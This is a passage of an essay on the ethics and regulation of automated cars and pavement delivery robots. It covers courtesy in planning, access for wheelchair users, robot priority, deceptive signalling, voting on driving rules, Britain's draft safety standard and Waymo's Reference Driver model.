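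The second baseline can demand too much. In one simulation, an obstacle blocked the automated car's lane while a human driver approached in the other lane. The automated car reversed to hold up the vehicle behind it until the human driver had passed. The inconvenience to that vehicle didn't count. Sun and colleagues admit this may not be practical on real roads.

A better baseline would be what the other person could expect from a car that respected their right of way and kept a safe distance. The car's own bad driving would then no longer count as normal. A driver facing a give-way sign would be expected to wait, but a pedestrian on a crossing would not. Designers would still have to decide who should go first where the law doesn't settle priority, for example when two cars meet on a narrow street.

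*Socially-Compatible Behavior Design of Autonomous Vehicles with Verification on Real Human Data* (2020) measures a car's courtesy by how little it changes the other driver's behaviour. This measure has a different weakness, because a frightened driver who keeps going straight counts as undisturbed.

After choosing a baseline, a designer must still set the courtesy weight, λ. Sun and colleagues fitted a cost function to 100 lane changes by human drivers on a Californian highway and tested it on another 53. With the courtesy term, the planned paths were closer to what the drivers had done and left more room for the driver behind, which suggests that people are courteous to some degree. But Sun and colleagues warn that human driving may not be the right model for a car, and they suggest a higher weight than people use, particularly for cars with no passengers. That seems right, because an empty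 taxi delays no passengers when it gives way.

More courtesy doesn't improve everything at once. *A simulation study of cooperative and autonomous vehicles (CAV)* compared five strategies and found that courteous vehicles could benefit too, particularly in heavy traffic. But in moderate and heavy traffic, the strategy called egoism kept vehicles moving better than altruism did at the same level of courtesy. It was also fairer but less safe.

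### How people react to these cars

Researchers have rarely tested such planners on people. *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* reviews the tests. Sadigh and colleagues developed one of the most influential planners that predict human reactions and tested it on eight people in a simulator with a view from above. Li and colleagues asked 24 people how safe and comfortable they felt, but each person encountered the car only three times. Sun and colleagues cite Sadigh's work as an example of planning that leads cars to cut people off or inch forward at junctions. In the merging study mentioned earlier, Sadigh's planner controlled the automated vehicles that a participant found reckless.

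People's own driving styles affect how they react to automated cars. *Driver-Automated Vehicle Interaction in Mixed Traffic* studied responses to automated cars that drive more defensively than the average person. Aggressive drivers felt more anxious and less safe with these cars than with human drivers, and were more likely to take advantage of them. Moderate drivers also felt more anxious, while defensive drivers reacted the same way to both. To account for differences in driving style, *TGLD* (2025) recruited 18 aggressive and 18 defensive drivers to test a planner that chooses where to merge by judging how willing nearby drivers are to cooperate.

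An aggressive driver's annoyance at a car that slows down too often is a weak complaint, because the driver mostly loses a little time. But a designer can't ignore it, because the study found that anxious drivers also behave more aggressively, and suggests that this might cause more collisions, which would harm other people. Signalling early and slowing smoothly might reduce the annoyance without making the car less considerate.

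### Making room on the pavement

Delivery robots are small wheeled machines that carry food and groceries along pavements. The review *Towards Developing Socially Compliant Automated Vehicles* (2025) says that research on robots among pedestrians could help designers of automated cars, but that the two kinds of encounter differ. For example, pavements have no lanes, and people on them stop, turn round and walk side by side.

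In June 2026, Coral Gables in Florida limited delivery robots to 11 kilometres an hour on pavements and required them to always give way. The city also barred them from standing still for more than 30 minutes unless they were collecting or delivering. It could not ban the robots or limit their number, because state law gives them rights similar to a pedestrian's, according to Infobae's *Coral Gables aprueba nuevas reglas para robots de delivery* (2026). The vice-mayor, Rhonda Anderson, said the robots did not move aside for disabled people and kept to the middle of even wide pavements.

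Eleven kilometres an hour is about twice walking pace. A robot braking gently, at 2 metres per second squared, needs about 2.3 metres to stop from that speed and about half a metre from 5 kilometres an hour. World Journal's *法規研議中 聖荷西擬允許送貨機器人上路 引發公共安全爭議*, a report on planned rules in San José, gives the weight of Serve Robotics' robots as 73 kilograms. By the collision formula used earlier, a robot of that weight travelling at 11 kilometres an hour would change the speed of a standing 25-kilogram child by about 8 kilometres an hour. Robots should therefore slow to walking pace well before they reach anyone, and stop for children, who may run towards them out of curiosity.

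A robot that stops can still block a wheelchair user. Suppose a robot 60 centimetres wide stops on a pavement 1.5 metres wide as a wheelchair 70 centimetres wide approaches. Only 20 centimetres remain for all the gaps between the robot, the wheelchair, the wall and the kerb. A person on foot can step into the road, but the wheelchair user may have to go back to the last dropped kerb. If the reward function penalises only collisions and close passes by a moving robot, the stationary robot incurs no penalty. A better measure is the width the robot leaves free. To leave enough, the robot may have to pull into a driveway before the two meet, or reverse.

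Designing for the average pedestrian hides this problem. Suppose that moving aside delays the robot's delivery by 10 seconds. Stepping round the robot delays a person on foot by 1 second, while going back to a dropped kerb delays a wheelchair user by 80 seconds. If one person in 100 uses a wheelchair, the average delay is about 1.8 seconds, so a prosocial robot that uses this average will never move aside. One that reliably recognises wheelchairs will move aside for their users. Making room for everyone is safer because it also protects people whom the software fails to classify.

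Blind pedestrians can't see a robot's lights or flag, and they may walk into one that stops silently. Robots can also help them by reporting obstacles such as badly parked scooters, and Coco Robotics has partnered with the navigation app BlindSquare to do this, according to Tu in *Could delivery robots help pay for better city sidewalks?* But blind people shouldn't need the app for robots to keep clear of them, just as cyclists shouldn't have to carry transponders.

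The same reasoning applies inside buildings, where people often have less choice of route. In a hospital, for example, a robot should wait where the corridor is wide enough for a bed to get past it, and it should let people take the lift first if there isn't room for everyone.

### How often do robots get in people's way?

In 2026, delivery robots smashed two glass bus shelters in Chicago within a week. The Spokesman-Review's *Food delivery robots shatter 2 Chicago bus shelters* reports that one robot belonged to Serve and the other to Coco, which said its robots had never hit such a structure before in more than a million miles. That figure doesn't measure how often people had to step aside. John Roberts, a Chicago resident, says people frequently step into the street to avoid the robots, and that he saw a report of somebody being hit by a robot's safety flag. MyJoyOnline's *'We had to get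 out of the way'* reports that about 4,400 people had signed his petition to suspend the robots. The operator Starship Technologies replies that its robots are perfectly safe and that perceptions need to change.

In Santa Monica, where Coco runs 50 to 100 robots, the official in charge told Tu that complaints were infrequent. This is some evidence that robots and people can share pavements, but few people would report having to step aside for a second or two. People also may not know whom to tell. In Glendale, California, even councillors did not know at first which company had put robots on their pavements.

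Cities have responded very differently to robots on pavements. Toronto has banned them since 2021, San Francisco restricts them to less busy areas, and Chicago has banned them from two small areas. Glendale considered a temporary ban but approved a one-year trial in which two companies may run 30 robots each. According to Butcher's *Privacy Issues and Flock Cameras*, the city can cancel its agreements with 30 days' notice. A short trial with a limited fleet makes sense when nobody knows how often robots get in people's way, as long as the city counts these encounters as well as crashes.

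### Should a robot ever go before a person?

On 14 October 2026, police in Philadelphia arrested Carolyn Marvin, a 78-year-old retired professor, for refusing to let an Uber Eats robot pass. Hunt (2026), in *A retired Penn professor has been blocking Uber Eats robots for months*, reports that she was protesting against companies that replace delivery workers, and that she takes care never to block pedestrians. She told CNN she had thought she "had more rights than the robot did", according to Hindustan Times' *Retired college professor, 78, arrested for blocking delivery robot in Philadelphia*.

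Pennsylvania law classifies delivery robots as pedestrians. Drivers must yield to them at crosswalks, but the robots must give way to pedestrians and cyclists. Operators who break the rules can be fined $25 to $1,000, according to Infobae's *Bloquear robots que hacen domicilios puede llevarte a la cárcel* (2026). The robot had to give way to Marvin, but the police still ordered her to move, because her right to walk past first didn't include a right to hold the robot in place. Marvin says she usually delays the robots by 10 to 15 minutes. Doing that to a human courier would probably be wrong without a good reason, and she may have one. She plans to contest the charge as a violation of her right to protest.

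The conflict was between Marvin and those who share her concerns, on one side, and a customer waiting for lunch and a company with a delivery to make, on the other. A robot has no interests of its own, so any claim it has to go first comes from the people it serves. That claim is weak for most deliveries, but it is strong when a robot is carrying a defibrillator to somebody whose heart has stopped, and pedestrians should let that robot through as they would a paramedic.

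Adding up the time saved and lost leaves out who benefits and what else people lose. Suppose a robot saves its customer a 20-minute walk but makes 60 people step aside, delaying each by 2 seconds. It saves ten times as much time as it takes from them, but they get none of the benefit, and the delay isn't their main objection. Roberts's family had to dodge a robot on the "one strip reserved for walking". If robots have priority there, people lose the one part of the street where they could walk without watching for traffic.

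Companies argue that their robots replace car trips, which would make the roads safer for pedestrians. Sheri Burns, a disability advocate in San José, worries about robots blocking wheelchairs but also hopes that they will give people with limited mobility more ways to get groceries. These are good reasons to allow robots on pavements, but not to give them priority over pedestrians, because a robot that always gives way can still deliver, just a little later.

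Giving robots priority over drivers at crosswalks is easier to justify, even though drivers are people too, because drivers should brake for anything on a crossing without first having to work out what it is. When two robots meet, they need a rule for which goes first, but any rule will do. Tu describes two robots in Miami that blocked each other until one backed out.

### Horns, edging forward and feigned hesitation

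Software can learn to pressure people without anyone programming it to. If a planner predicts how people will react and is penalized for delay, it may edge forward because that makes them stop. Whether a signal is acceptable depends on whether it shows people what the vehicle is about to do, frightens them, or misleads them.

A car's horn can warn somebody of danger, but sounding it at an old man who is crossing slowly only makes him uncomfortable or afraid. On a pavement, a robot can play a spoken "excuse me" once and then wait or go round. This is a request that people are free to refuse. If the robot repeats the message louder or moves closer, it pressures them, and a deaf person may not know why it is approaching.

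Edging forward can be fair between cars, as in the left turn described earlier. But a pedestrian has no car body for protection and can't be sure the vehicle will stop. Edging towards a pedestrian is therefore a threat, even at walking pace, and the earlier objections to threats apply.

It is deceptive for a car to slow down as if to give way and then accelerate once the other driver has relaxed. Even when nobody gets hurt, such feints make genuine slowing less useful as a signal. If a fleet slows near crossings 1,000 times and 50 of these are feints, pedestrians who step out whenever a car slows will be wrong one time in 20. They will have to wait for every car to stop completely, even those that are giving way.

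If a whole fleet of cars bluffs in the same way, people will soon learn to recognise the bluff. It will then stop working, and people will no longer trust the cars' other signals. This answers the objection that a car that never bluffs will lose out to human drivers who do. A better test for designers is whether a signal would still work if everybody knew why the vehicle gave it. A polite request would, but a feint works only if people don't know its purpose.

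Companies can also appeal to people's sympathy. Each Serve robot in Chicago has a name, which may make people more patient when one is in their way. That seems harmless if the robot also makes room for them. But a company whose robot played a sad sound whenever somebody blocked it would be using people's kindness to speed up its deliveries.

### When local custom is unfair

Some customs only help people coordinate, such as which side to pass each other on. Either side works if everyone uses the same one. Cars and robots should follow local practice in such matters. Other customs determine who has to wait. The Portland drivers mentioned earlier, for example, made black pedestrians wait longer than white ones. A car could pick up that habit by imitating such drivers, or by using a weight on courtesy fitted to their driving.

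For *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025), Suryana, Calvert and colleagues interviewed 18 experts about what automated cars should take into account, including when one comes up behind a cyclist on a road with solid double lines. The experts consistently put safety first and were more flexible about obeying the rules. Suryana and colleagues argue that a car's behaviour should follow human reasons, meaning considerations that justify an action, whatever people's actual motives are. Prejudice therefore wouldn't count as a reason. But somebody still has to judge which local habits are justified, and experts may overlook the people those habits disadvantage.

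In some places, drivers rarely stop for pedestrians at crossings. This custom favours people in cars over people on foot, many of whom are children or can't afford a car. But if an automated car ignores the custom and stops suddenly, the driver behind may swing round it and hit a pedestrian who has started to cross. This danger is a good reason for the car to slow down early and visibly, and to stay out of the path of anyone already crossing, but it doesn't justify driving past people who have the right of way.

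A car can also treat groups unequally without copying any unfair custom. If older drivers leave longer gaps, for example, a car that always merges into the longest gap will cut in on them more often than on others. Its reward function doesn't include age, so reading the function wouldn't reveal the problem. The developer would have to record whom its cars delay and compare the groups. That means classifying strangers by age, race or disability from camera footage, and some of them would reasonably object.

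## Who should decide how automated cars drive, and by what standard?

Most of the choices discussed so far require somebody to pick a number, such as the shortest gap a car will accept or the room it leaves a cyclist. Riders, companies, regulators and the public all have some claim to pick it. Himmelreich thinks reasonable people will keep disagreeing about the values behind such numbers, so a society can't wait for philosophers to settle them. It needs a political answer, a rule that people can accept as fairly made even if they would have chosen differently. A cyclist who wanted two metres of room has much more reason to respect a limit of one and a half if a parliament set it after hearing her side than if an engineer chose it in private.

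A legislature can decide how automated cars should drive without voting on every weight in the reward function. It can leave some choices to companies or riders, as long as it can take them back if the results are bad.

### A setting for each rider

Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017), in *The Ethical Knob*, propose a knob that lets passengers decide how their car should behave in an accident it can't avoid. Each position corresponds to a different moral principle. One might put the passengers first, and another might count everybody equally. Manufacturers would have to offer the choice and make sure that the car carried it out. Nobody would then have to ride in a car that follows principles they reject. But the passengers' choice would also affect everyone else on the road, who would have no say in it.

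Gogoll and Müller argued in the same year for one mandatory setting. They say personal settings would probably lead to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does better by acting selfishly whatever the others do, but everyone ends up worse off than if they had all cooperated. So they think a car that might sacrifice its passengers would still be in those passengers' interest, despite the common view that people would refuse to ride in one.

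The table shows an invented case in which you and another person each ride in your own automated car. Setting a car to protect its passenger lowers that passenger's yearly risk of death by 2 in a million and raises the other person's by 5 in a million. Each cell gives your risk first and the other person's second.

| | Other car minimises total harm | Other car protects its passenger |
|---|---|---|
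| Your car minimises total harm | 10, 10 | 15, 8 |
| Your car protects you | 8, 15 | 13, 13 |

Whatever the other person chooses, your risk is lower by 2 if your car protects you. If the other person reasons the same way, you both end up with a risk of 13 instead of 10. A mandatory setting would keep you both at 10. Other numbers give the same result as long as the selfish setting lowers its owner's risk but raises other people's risk by more.

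The dilemma depends on people caring mostly about themselves. If you counted somebody else's risk 0.4 times as heavily as your own, the selfish setting's benefit to you, 2, would equal the harm to others as you weighed it, 5 × 0.4 = 2, so you would have no reason to choose it. In a representative German survey by Krügel, participants choosing manoeuvres for automated cars in ordinary traffic were willing to take risks themselves to benefit other road users. The dilemma may therefore be milder for everyday risks than for crashes. But people may be more generous in a survey than when choosing settings for a car that will carry their children.

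The argument also depends on both people being in cars. If your car protects you by putting a cyclist at greater risk, she has no setting that can do the same to you. A mandatory setting that protects her therefore doesn't benefit you unless you also cycle, so the case for protecting her has to rest on fairness instead of mutual advantage.

*No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles* rejects both personal and mandatory ethics settings and argues for having none. This might work for crash dilemmas, since a manufacturer can simply make the car brake as hard as possible. It can't work for ordinary traffic because, as Krügel points out, cars distribute risk there whether or not anyone intends them to. For example, a car has to pass cyclists at some distance, even if it has no setting for how closely to pass them.

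### Do these arguments apply to speed profiles?

Tesla's speed profiles already let people choose a driving style for ordinary traffic. In the earlier example of a left turn with an oncoming car every four seconds, an aggressive profile saves the passenger 8 seconds per turn compared with an assertive one, but it pressures an oncoming driver to brake in 46 per cent of turns. If being forced to brake is as bad as losing 30 seconds, oncoming drivers lose the equivalent of about 14 seconds per turn on average. If everyone chose the aggressive profile, and people turned left about as often as they met someone else turning left, each person would be worse off by the equivalent of about 6 seconds per turn. They would therefore all benefit from a rule against it.

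The result changes if another car is waiting behind, because that car also gains 8 seconds and the total gain of 16 seconds is more than the time others lose. People who turn, queue and drive straight on equally often would then do better without the rule. The prisoner's dilemma therefore supports banning aggressive profiles only on some streets, and a general ban has to rest on the earlier objection about consent.

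Riders would also notice the effect of a speed profile every day, whereas few would ever find out what their crash setting did. Someone who is late can see that an aggressive profile saves minutes, so they would be more tempted to choose it. They would also have less excuse, because they risk losing time rather than their life.

Riders can still reasonably choose some things, such as how sharply the car corners on an empty road, because these mostly affect the people inside. A developer can offer driving profiles that differ in these ways but all keep the same minimum gap and passing distance.

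### Learning a rule from votes

The public could decide by voting on examples. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, built a system that does this with answers from the Moral Machine, a website that shows visitors a car whose brakes have failed and asks which of two groups it should spare. The system works in four steps:

1. People compare pairs of outcomes. About 1.3 million visitors made 18.3 million comparisons.
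2. Software learns each voter's weights. It describes an outcome by 23 features, such as the number of victims and whether they were crossing legally, and looks for the weights that best explain the voter's choices.
3. The software averages the weights of all the voters.
4. When a car faces a dilemma, it scores each option with the average weights and takes the one with the highest score.

Noothigattu and colleagues prove that, given their model, the option favoured by the average weights would also win under any of the common voting rules. In cases with two options, the average weights picked the same winner as a simulated vote by the individual models 98 per cent of the time. Averaging therefore rarely changed the winner, but this doesn't show that the models describe the voters accurately. In a separate test on artificial voters, models learned from 30 comparisons per voter picked the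 right winner 84 per cent of the time, but visitors to the Moral Machine made only about 14 comparisons each.

Voters could choose a driving style in a similar way by comparing clips of overtaking instead of crashes. Noothigattu and colleagues concede that the Moral Machine leaves out probabilities and degrees of harm, so the features would have to change.

Averaging treats minorities badly, as Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, show with a simple model of two groups. Suppose that 70 per cent of voters are drivers who care only about saving time, and 30 per cent are cyclists who care only about having room. The average weights are 0.7 on time and 0.3 on room. If we draw each group's weights as an arrow, the arrows are 90 degrees apart, and the average points 23 degrees away from the drivers' arrow. If every kind of dispute is equally common,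 then

share of disputes the minority wins = angle from majority to average / angle from majority to minority

The cyclists therefore win 23/90, or about 26 per cent, of the disputes, although they make up 30 per cent of the voters. If they also want slower traffic, they disagree more strongly with the other voters (the arrows are 150 degrees apart) and so win only about one dispute in eight.

Dishonest voting makes this worse. The drivers could claim to dislike giving cyclists room, with a weight of −0.43 on room and 0.90 on time. Averaging their votes with the cyclists' honest ones would then put zero weight on room, and the drivers would win every dispute. Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority wins every dispute if both groups vote strategically and settle on fixed votes that neither wants to change. Letting a randomly chosen voter decide each case would give the cyclists their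 30 per cent of disputes and leave nobody a reason to lie. But a cyclist would find it hard to predict whether a car would leave her room, and she may well think its behaviour arbitrary.

*Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) tests voting rules that aim to give each group its share over a long series of decisions. It treats countries as the voters, because each person's 13 answers are too few to model that person well. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) does the same with 137 countries. Grouping people by country may produce better models, but it hides minorities within each country. If cyclists are a tenth of the population in every country, each country's weights will mostly reflect the other nine tenths.

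Even a perfectly proportional vote can produce an unjust rule. The Moral Machine shows voters the victims' sex and some victims' professions, and Noothigattu and colleagues ask whether such things should determine who lives. If three voters in ten are prejudiced, a proportional rule decides three cases in ten according to their prejudice. The law therefore has to settle some questions before anyone votes. Noothigattu and colleagues' system allows for this, since it uses a vote only when legal constraints don't settle the matter, and they consider adding ethical and legal principles the most important next step.

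It also matters who votes. Some of the same researchers used the method to help a Pittsburgh charity distribute donated food. A few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and employees voted, many of them on up to 100 comparisons, and the resulting models predicted their choices about 90 per cent of the time. A city could invite cyclists, wheelchair users, bus drivers and taxi passengers to vote on driving style in the same way. They would know more about the problem than most visitors to a website, although someone would have to decide how many voters each group gets.

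### The case for leaving it to companies

Companies know their software best and can correct it within weeks. If each chooses its own driving style, cities can also compare the results. A single rule written too early might lock in a mistake for years. Liability law gives companies a reason to choose well, because a company that has to pay for crashes will look for cheap ways to prevent them.

Suppose that passing cyclists more widely costs a taxi company 2 cents of its car's time per pass. If this prevents one crash in every 10 million passes, and a crash would cost the company $1 million in damages, passing widely saves an average of 10 cents per pass, so the company should do it. But if the wider pass only prevents cyclists from being frightened, the company saves nothing, because hardly anybody sues over a fright. Liability therefore does fairly well at preventing injuries but badly at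 preventing harms for which courts won't award damages, and most considerate driving is about avoiding such harms.

The United States comes fairly close to this arrangement. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the federal regulator mostly steps in after a problem appears, as it did with Tesla's rolling stops and Waymo's school buses. States can add their own controls, as California's motor vehicle department did for Waymo's freeway trips. New software reaches the road quickly under this system, and the public learns what it does at about the time it is released. Tesla's rolling-stop function was in use for more than a year before the recall.

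### How Britain chose its standard

Britain decided to set a standard before automated cars arrive in large numbers. The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, which recommend changes to the law, spent four years reviewing the subject. According to the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), they consulted on three possible standards: as safe as a competent and careful human driver, as safe as a human driver who doesn't cause a fault accident, or safer overall than the average human driver. Every respondent wanted the cars to be safer than human drivers in general, but beyond that they disagreed, in the way Himmelreich describes. So in January 2022 the Commissions left the decision to the elected government, recommending that the law require the transport secretary to publish a standard.

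The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 followed this advice. Before a car may drive itself on British roads, the transport secretary must decide whether it can travel autonomously, safely and legally, with particular regard to a published statement of safety principles. These principles must aim to ensure that authorised cars are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and that they make British roads safer. This is a minimum, and the government may demand more. The transport secretary must also report every year on how the cars perform.

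The government published a draft statement on 17 June 2026 that chose the minimum standard, that of a careful and competent driver. It argues that such a driver is already better than the average one, because the average includes drunk and distracted people. This is correct, but the same argument supports any standard above the average.

The Department for Transport also objects that nobody has defined a higher standard. When it asked for evidence in 2025, respondents listed many of the same behaviours for a better driver as for a careful and competent one. But the responses did not produce a clear definition of careful and competent driving either, so the objection applies almost as strongly to the standard the government chose.

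A better argument concerns delay. Suppose that a fleet under the lower standard would injure 80 per cent fewer people than human drivers do, and one under a higher standard 85 per cent fewer, but two years later. If both fleets drive the same distance each year, the stricter standard has prevented as many injuries after T years when

0.80 × T = 0.85 × (T − 2)

which gives T = 34. With these invented figures, waiting would take a generation to pay off. This is a good reason to start with the lower standard, but the government could still raise it once the cars are on the road.

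Many respondents wanted a higher standard than this one. When the previous government proposed this standard, 56 per cent of respondents supported it and 39 per cent opposed it. Some respondents in 2025 thought it was unambitious for machines that never get tired. Others expected a higher standard to slow down developers, and one worried that very cautious cars would provoke human drivers to drive more aggressively. The research company DG Cities found that a higher standard could significantly increase public support, even though many people in its survey did not treat safety as a priority.

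The government also commissioned six workshops in three places, where members of the public discussed the standard. Participants moderately supported it and accepted it more readily once they understood that it was higher than the average driver's, but they often found its wording ambiguous. They described good driving by what a driver does, such as anticipating hazards, rather than by crash rates. One participant suggested the advanced driving exam as a benchmark, and others liked the idea.

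Workshops have an advantage over a website that counts clicks, because people can ask what a standard means and change their minds. But Parliament had already set a minimum for the standard these participants were advising on, and six workshops can't represent a country. The participants gave the government evidence about public opinion, and the decision stayed with ministers.

### What the ten principles leave open

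The draft contains ten principles, shortened in the table below. Several of the questions they leave open have come up already.

| Draft principle | What somebody still has to decide |
|---|---|
| Obey traffic law and the Highway Code | How to join a motorway where everyone is speeding |
| Keep control of the vehicle | How hard the car may brake for something that may not be there |
| Predict and respond to hazards early | How likely a hazard must be before the car slows down |
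| Adapt to road and weather conditions | How much extra room to leave in the rain |
| Behave predictably | Whether to follow a local custom that differs from the Code |
| Improve safety for all, with no disproportionate increase in risk for any group | How large an increase is disproportionate |
| Interact safely with everyone, especially those most at risk | How much of a passenger's time consideration is worth |
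| Interact safely with emergency services | What to do when making way would break another rule |
| Stay within the limits of the design | How close to those limits to keep driving |
| Suit the territory | Which human drivers make a fair comparison |

The sixth principle matters most for the distribution of risk. A fleet that reduced the total number of injuries by endangering cyclists would violate it. The tenth affects cars that learn by imitation. Under it, data from human drivers should represent British drivers who are sober, attentive and law-abiding. That standard would exclude recordings of people who speed, but it might allow recordings of inconsiderate people who obey the law.

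The government considered a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have, and rejected it. British fleets are too small to provide enough data, police records are unreliable in some regions, and nobody can know a car's crash rate before it has driven. The shortage of data is a serious problem. At the American rate used earlier, human drivers would average about 1.9 injury crashes in half a million miles, but about 15 per cent of the time they would have none by chance. If a pilot fleet drove that far without an injury crash, its record would therefore be only weak evidence that it was safer than human drivers.

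The government will therefore judge behaviour, and it expects cars that behave like careful and competent drivers to be as safe as those drivers. But cars that behave this way in ordinary traffic may not be safe in rare situations. Waymo's cars would probably have passed most tests of ordinary driving in the months when they were driving past stopped school buses. A numerical measure of safety that is useless before authorisation can become useful once a fleet has driven tens of millions of miles, and the yearly report would be a natural place to include it.

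As of October 2026 the principles are not yet in force. The department still has to analyse the responses, and Parliament must approve the final statement, according to techUK's *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*. The technology trade body expects another consultation on the rest of the rules around the turn of the year. It supports the standard and the decision to avoid numerical targets, and asks for further guidance and for officials to apply the principles flexibly. Flexibility is sensible where two principles conflict. But most of the questions in the table will be settled in that guidance, or by developers if it leaves them out, so cyclists and pedestrians have as much reason as the industry to comment on it.

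### The same phrase in other countries

The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe, which writes vehicle rules that many countries share, has drafted a regulation with almost the same standard. According to the Department for Transport, automated cars would have to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. In June 2026 the British government expected the regulation to come into force in early 2027 if adopted. The manufacturer would also need a system for managing safety and a structured, evidence-based case that the car is free from unreasonable risk. A common rule lets a manufacturer sell the same car in several countries, and the British government treats this as a reason not to require more.

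The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more concrete definition of a careful and competent driver for systems that keep a car in its lane. It would be anyone who drives well enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. British officials have adapted the framework that driving examiners use, at first for commercial pilot schemes. An examiner's judgement is subjective, but examiners already decide whether people drive considerately enough to have a licence, and they don't work for a car company.

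A legislature can also avoid the hardest questions. An ethics commission did preparatory work for Germany's Autonomous Driving Act of 2021, but Kirchmair (2023), in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, still refers to the Act's "(non-)regulation" of moral dilemmas. If a law doesn't settle such a question, the companies that program the cars will have to.

### Waymo's reference driver

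A developer can't train or test a car against a phrase like "careful and competent driver", so it needs a model of that driver. In June 2026 Waymo (2026) introduced one called the Reference Driver, which it built with researchers at Delft University of Technology. The company describes it as a benchmark for how a careful and competent person avoids a collision, and uses it to assess its own cars. An earlier model, NIEON, represents a sober driver with their eyes on the road and mainly predicts when that driver would react. The Reference Driver also predicts whether they would brake, swerve or both.

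Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2025), in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*, explain how the underlying research model works. The simulated driver sees only what a person could see, so it can't detect a small difference in speed at a long distance. It predicts many ways in which the other vehicle might move, and favours those that follow traffic rules until that vehicle breaks one. At each step the model calculates how badly the current plan is likely to turn out, and it adds these amounts together as "surprise". The driver makes a new plan when

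surprise added up so far ≥ threshold

In one simulated case, a driver is following another vehicle at 15 metres per second, 1.5 seconds behind, when the vehicle ahead suddenly brakes. The driver needs 0.6 seconds to notice, another 0.6 for enough surprise to build up, and 0.2 to move a foot to the brake. The driver's car travels 21 metres before it starts to slow.

The model chooses a new plan by weighing several preferences: keeping up speed, staying in lane, avoiding harsh braking and steering, avoiding collisions or at least softening them, and keeping enough distance that a collision never becomes unavoidable. These preferences work much like a reward function. Schumann and colleagues distinguish the two because their model follows from a general theory of behaviour in which living things act to avoid surprise. But they tuned its parameters by hand until it behaved like the people in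 earlier studies. So a developer who tests a car against this benchmark is comparing two sets of weights that people chose.

Schumann and colleagues tested the tuned model at a simulated junction that had not been used to tune it. Another vehicle turned into the model's path, and the model collided about as often as people in a Canadian study had. It also reproduces human failures. When an oncoming vehicle veered straight towards them, most participants in a British driving simulator crashed, and the model crashed in 82 per cent of runs. When Schumann and colleagues had the model evaluate ten times as many plans, it crashed in 52 per cent.

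Those failures make the model useful for judging whether a person could have avoided a particular crash, but they also make it a low target for a machine, which can consider more plans and doesn't need time to move a foot. By this benchmark alone, a car that crashed in 80 per cent of such encounters would count as careful and competent. The benchmark makes sense as a minimum, which is how the British draft describes its own standard.

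Waymo's cars already seem to do better than the NIEON model. In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026) tested both in reconstructions of fatal crashes set off by someone else's dangerous driving. In the 16 conflicts compared, Waymo's software removed 93 per cent of the risk of serious injury and NIEON removed 84 per cent, so less than half as much risk remained with Waymo's software. But 16 simulated conflicts are a small sample, and they don't test how a car treats people who have made no mistake.

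### Who may define competence?

Waymo has a conflict of interest in writing the standard for its own cars. It has reduced the problem by publishing the research in a scientific journal and releasing the code, so outsiders can look for flaws. The licence covers research and teaching but not commercial use, which limits what competitors can do with the code. Waymo is also working with regulators and SAE, an engineering standards body, to agree on how to use such models. If a regulator adopts one, the regulator itself should at least choose the scenarios and set the threshold for passing.

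The result also depends on whose driving the model learns from. It imitates volunteers in driving simulators and drivers in earlier studies, so it shows how attentive people typically react. Calling those reactions careful and competent is a further judgement, which a Dutch examiner might not share. Schumann and colleagues tested the model only in British and North American settings. They warn that its assumptions may not hold elsewhere, including those about when a driver may enter somebody else's lane.

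The safety researcher Phil Koopman wants a standard that depends on context, as Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* explains. His careful and competent driver adjusts to the situation, and by that standard an attentive driver who reacts quickly may still be careless. The collision outside the Santa Monica school shows the difference, because Waymo defended how well the car braked but not how fast it approached. Waymo says the Reference Driver can also model how people avoid getting into a conflict. But the three situations in the published tests all involve another vehicle, and Schumann and colleagues acknowledge that the model would need further work to represent how drivers perceive a pedestrian stepping into the street.

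The model leaves out manners almost entirely. Other road users don't react to the simulated driver, so the model can't represent two people working out who goes first at a junction without lights, or a driver slowing down to let somebody merge. The simulated driver can't honk or flash its headlights. Its preferences also ignore other people's time and fear. It isn't penalized for passing a cyclist closely as long as a collision stays unlikely and avoidable, so a car could match the benchmark perfectly and still frighten every cyclist on its route.

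A public body can also set standards for courteous driving. Britain's Highway Code advises drivers to leave at least 1.5 metres when they overtake a cyclist at up to 30 miles per hour. Under the first draft principle, the transport secretary would consider that advice before authorising a car, and an inspector could use the car's sensor records to check whether it followed the advice. The Code gives no such figure for how long a car should wait before it starts to roll towards somebody who is crossing slowly, so each company will choose its own until a regulator sets one.

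## When is a wrong reward function a moral failure?

A company that sets its own standard for considerate driving can set it badly. People then need to know whether the company acted unethically or only made a mistake, because this determines whether they should blame it or just ask it to fix the software.

### Four ways to get a target wrong

Suppose that four teams each release an automated car, and cyclists complain about all four. The first team wants fast trips and doesn't mind frightening cyclists, who are not its customers. Its aim is bad, and its software achieves it. The second team wants to leave cyclists plenty of room but encodes that aim carelessly. It guesses how much weight the reward function should give to passing distance and never measures how closely the car passes. The third team is more thorough, and finds in thousands of tests that the car leaves a generous distance.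 It is surprised when motorcyclists on real streets start to overtake through the wide gap between the car and the cyclist, which nobody had seen before. The fourth team listens to cyclists and other road users, who disagree about the right distance, and makes a reasonable choice of 1.5 metres, although many of the cyclists wanted two.

Choosing a bad aim or encoding an aim carelessly is normally a moral failure. If the designers are honestly surprised by how the reward function turns out, they haven't failed morally, although the target still needs correcting and the company may owe compensation to anyone hurt. A reasonable choice isn't a moral failure either, even if the cyclists who wanted two metres of space turn out to be right.

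Tesla's engineers intended the cars to make rolling stops, so the problem there was the engineers' aim. Most of the flaws that Knox and colleagues found in published reward functions look like careless encoding, because a researcher whose function ranks a crash above staying parked presumably doesn't want crashes. This carelessness endangers nobody in a simulator, so it is mostly a scientific failing. It would become a moral failing if someone used the same function in a car on a public road.

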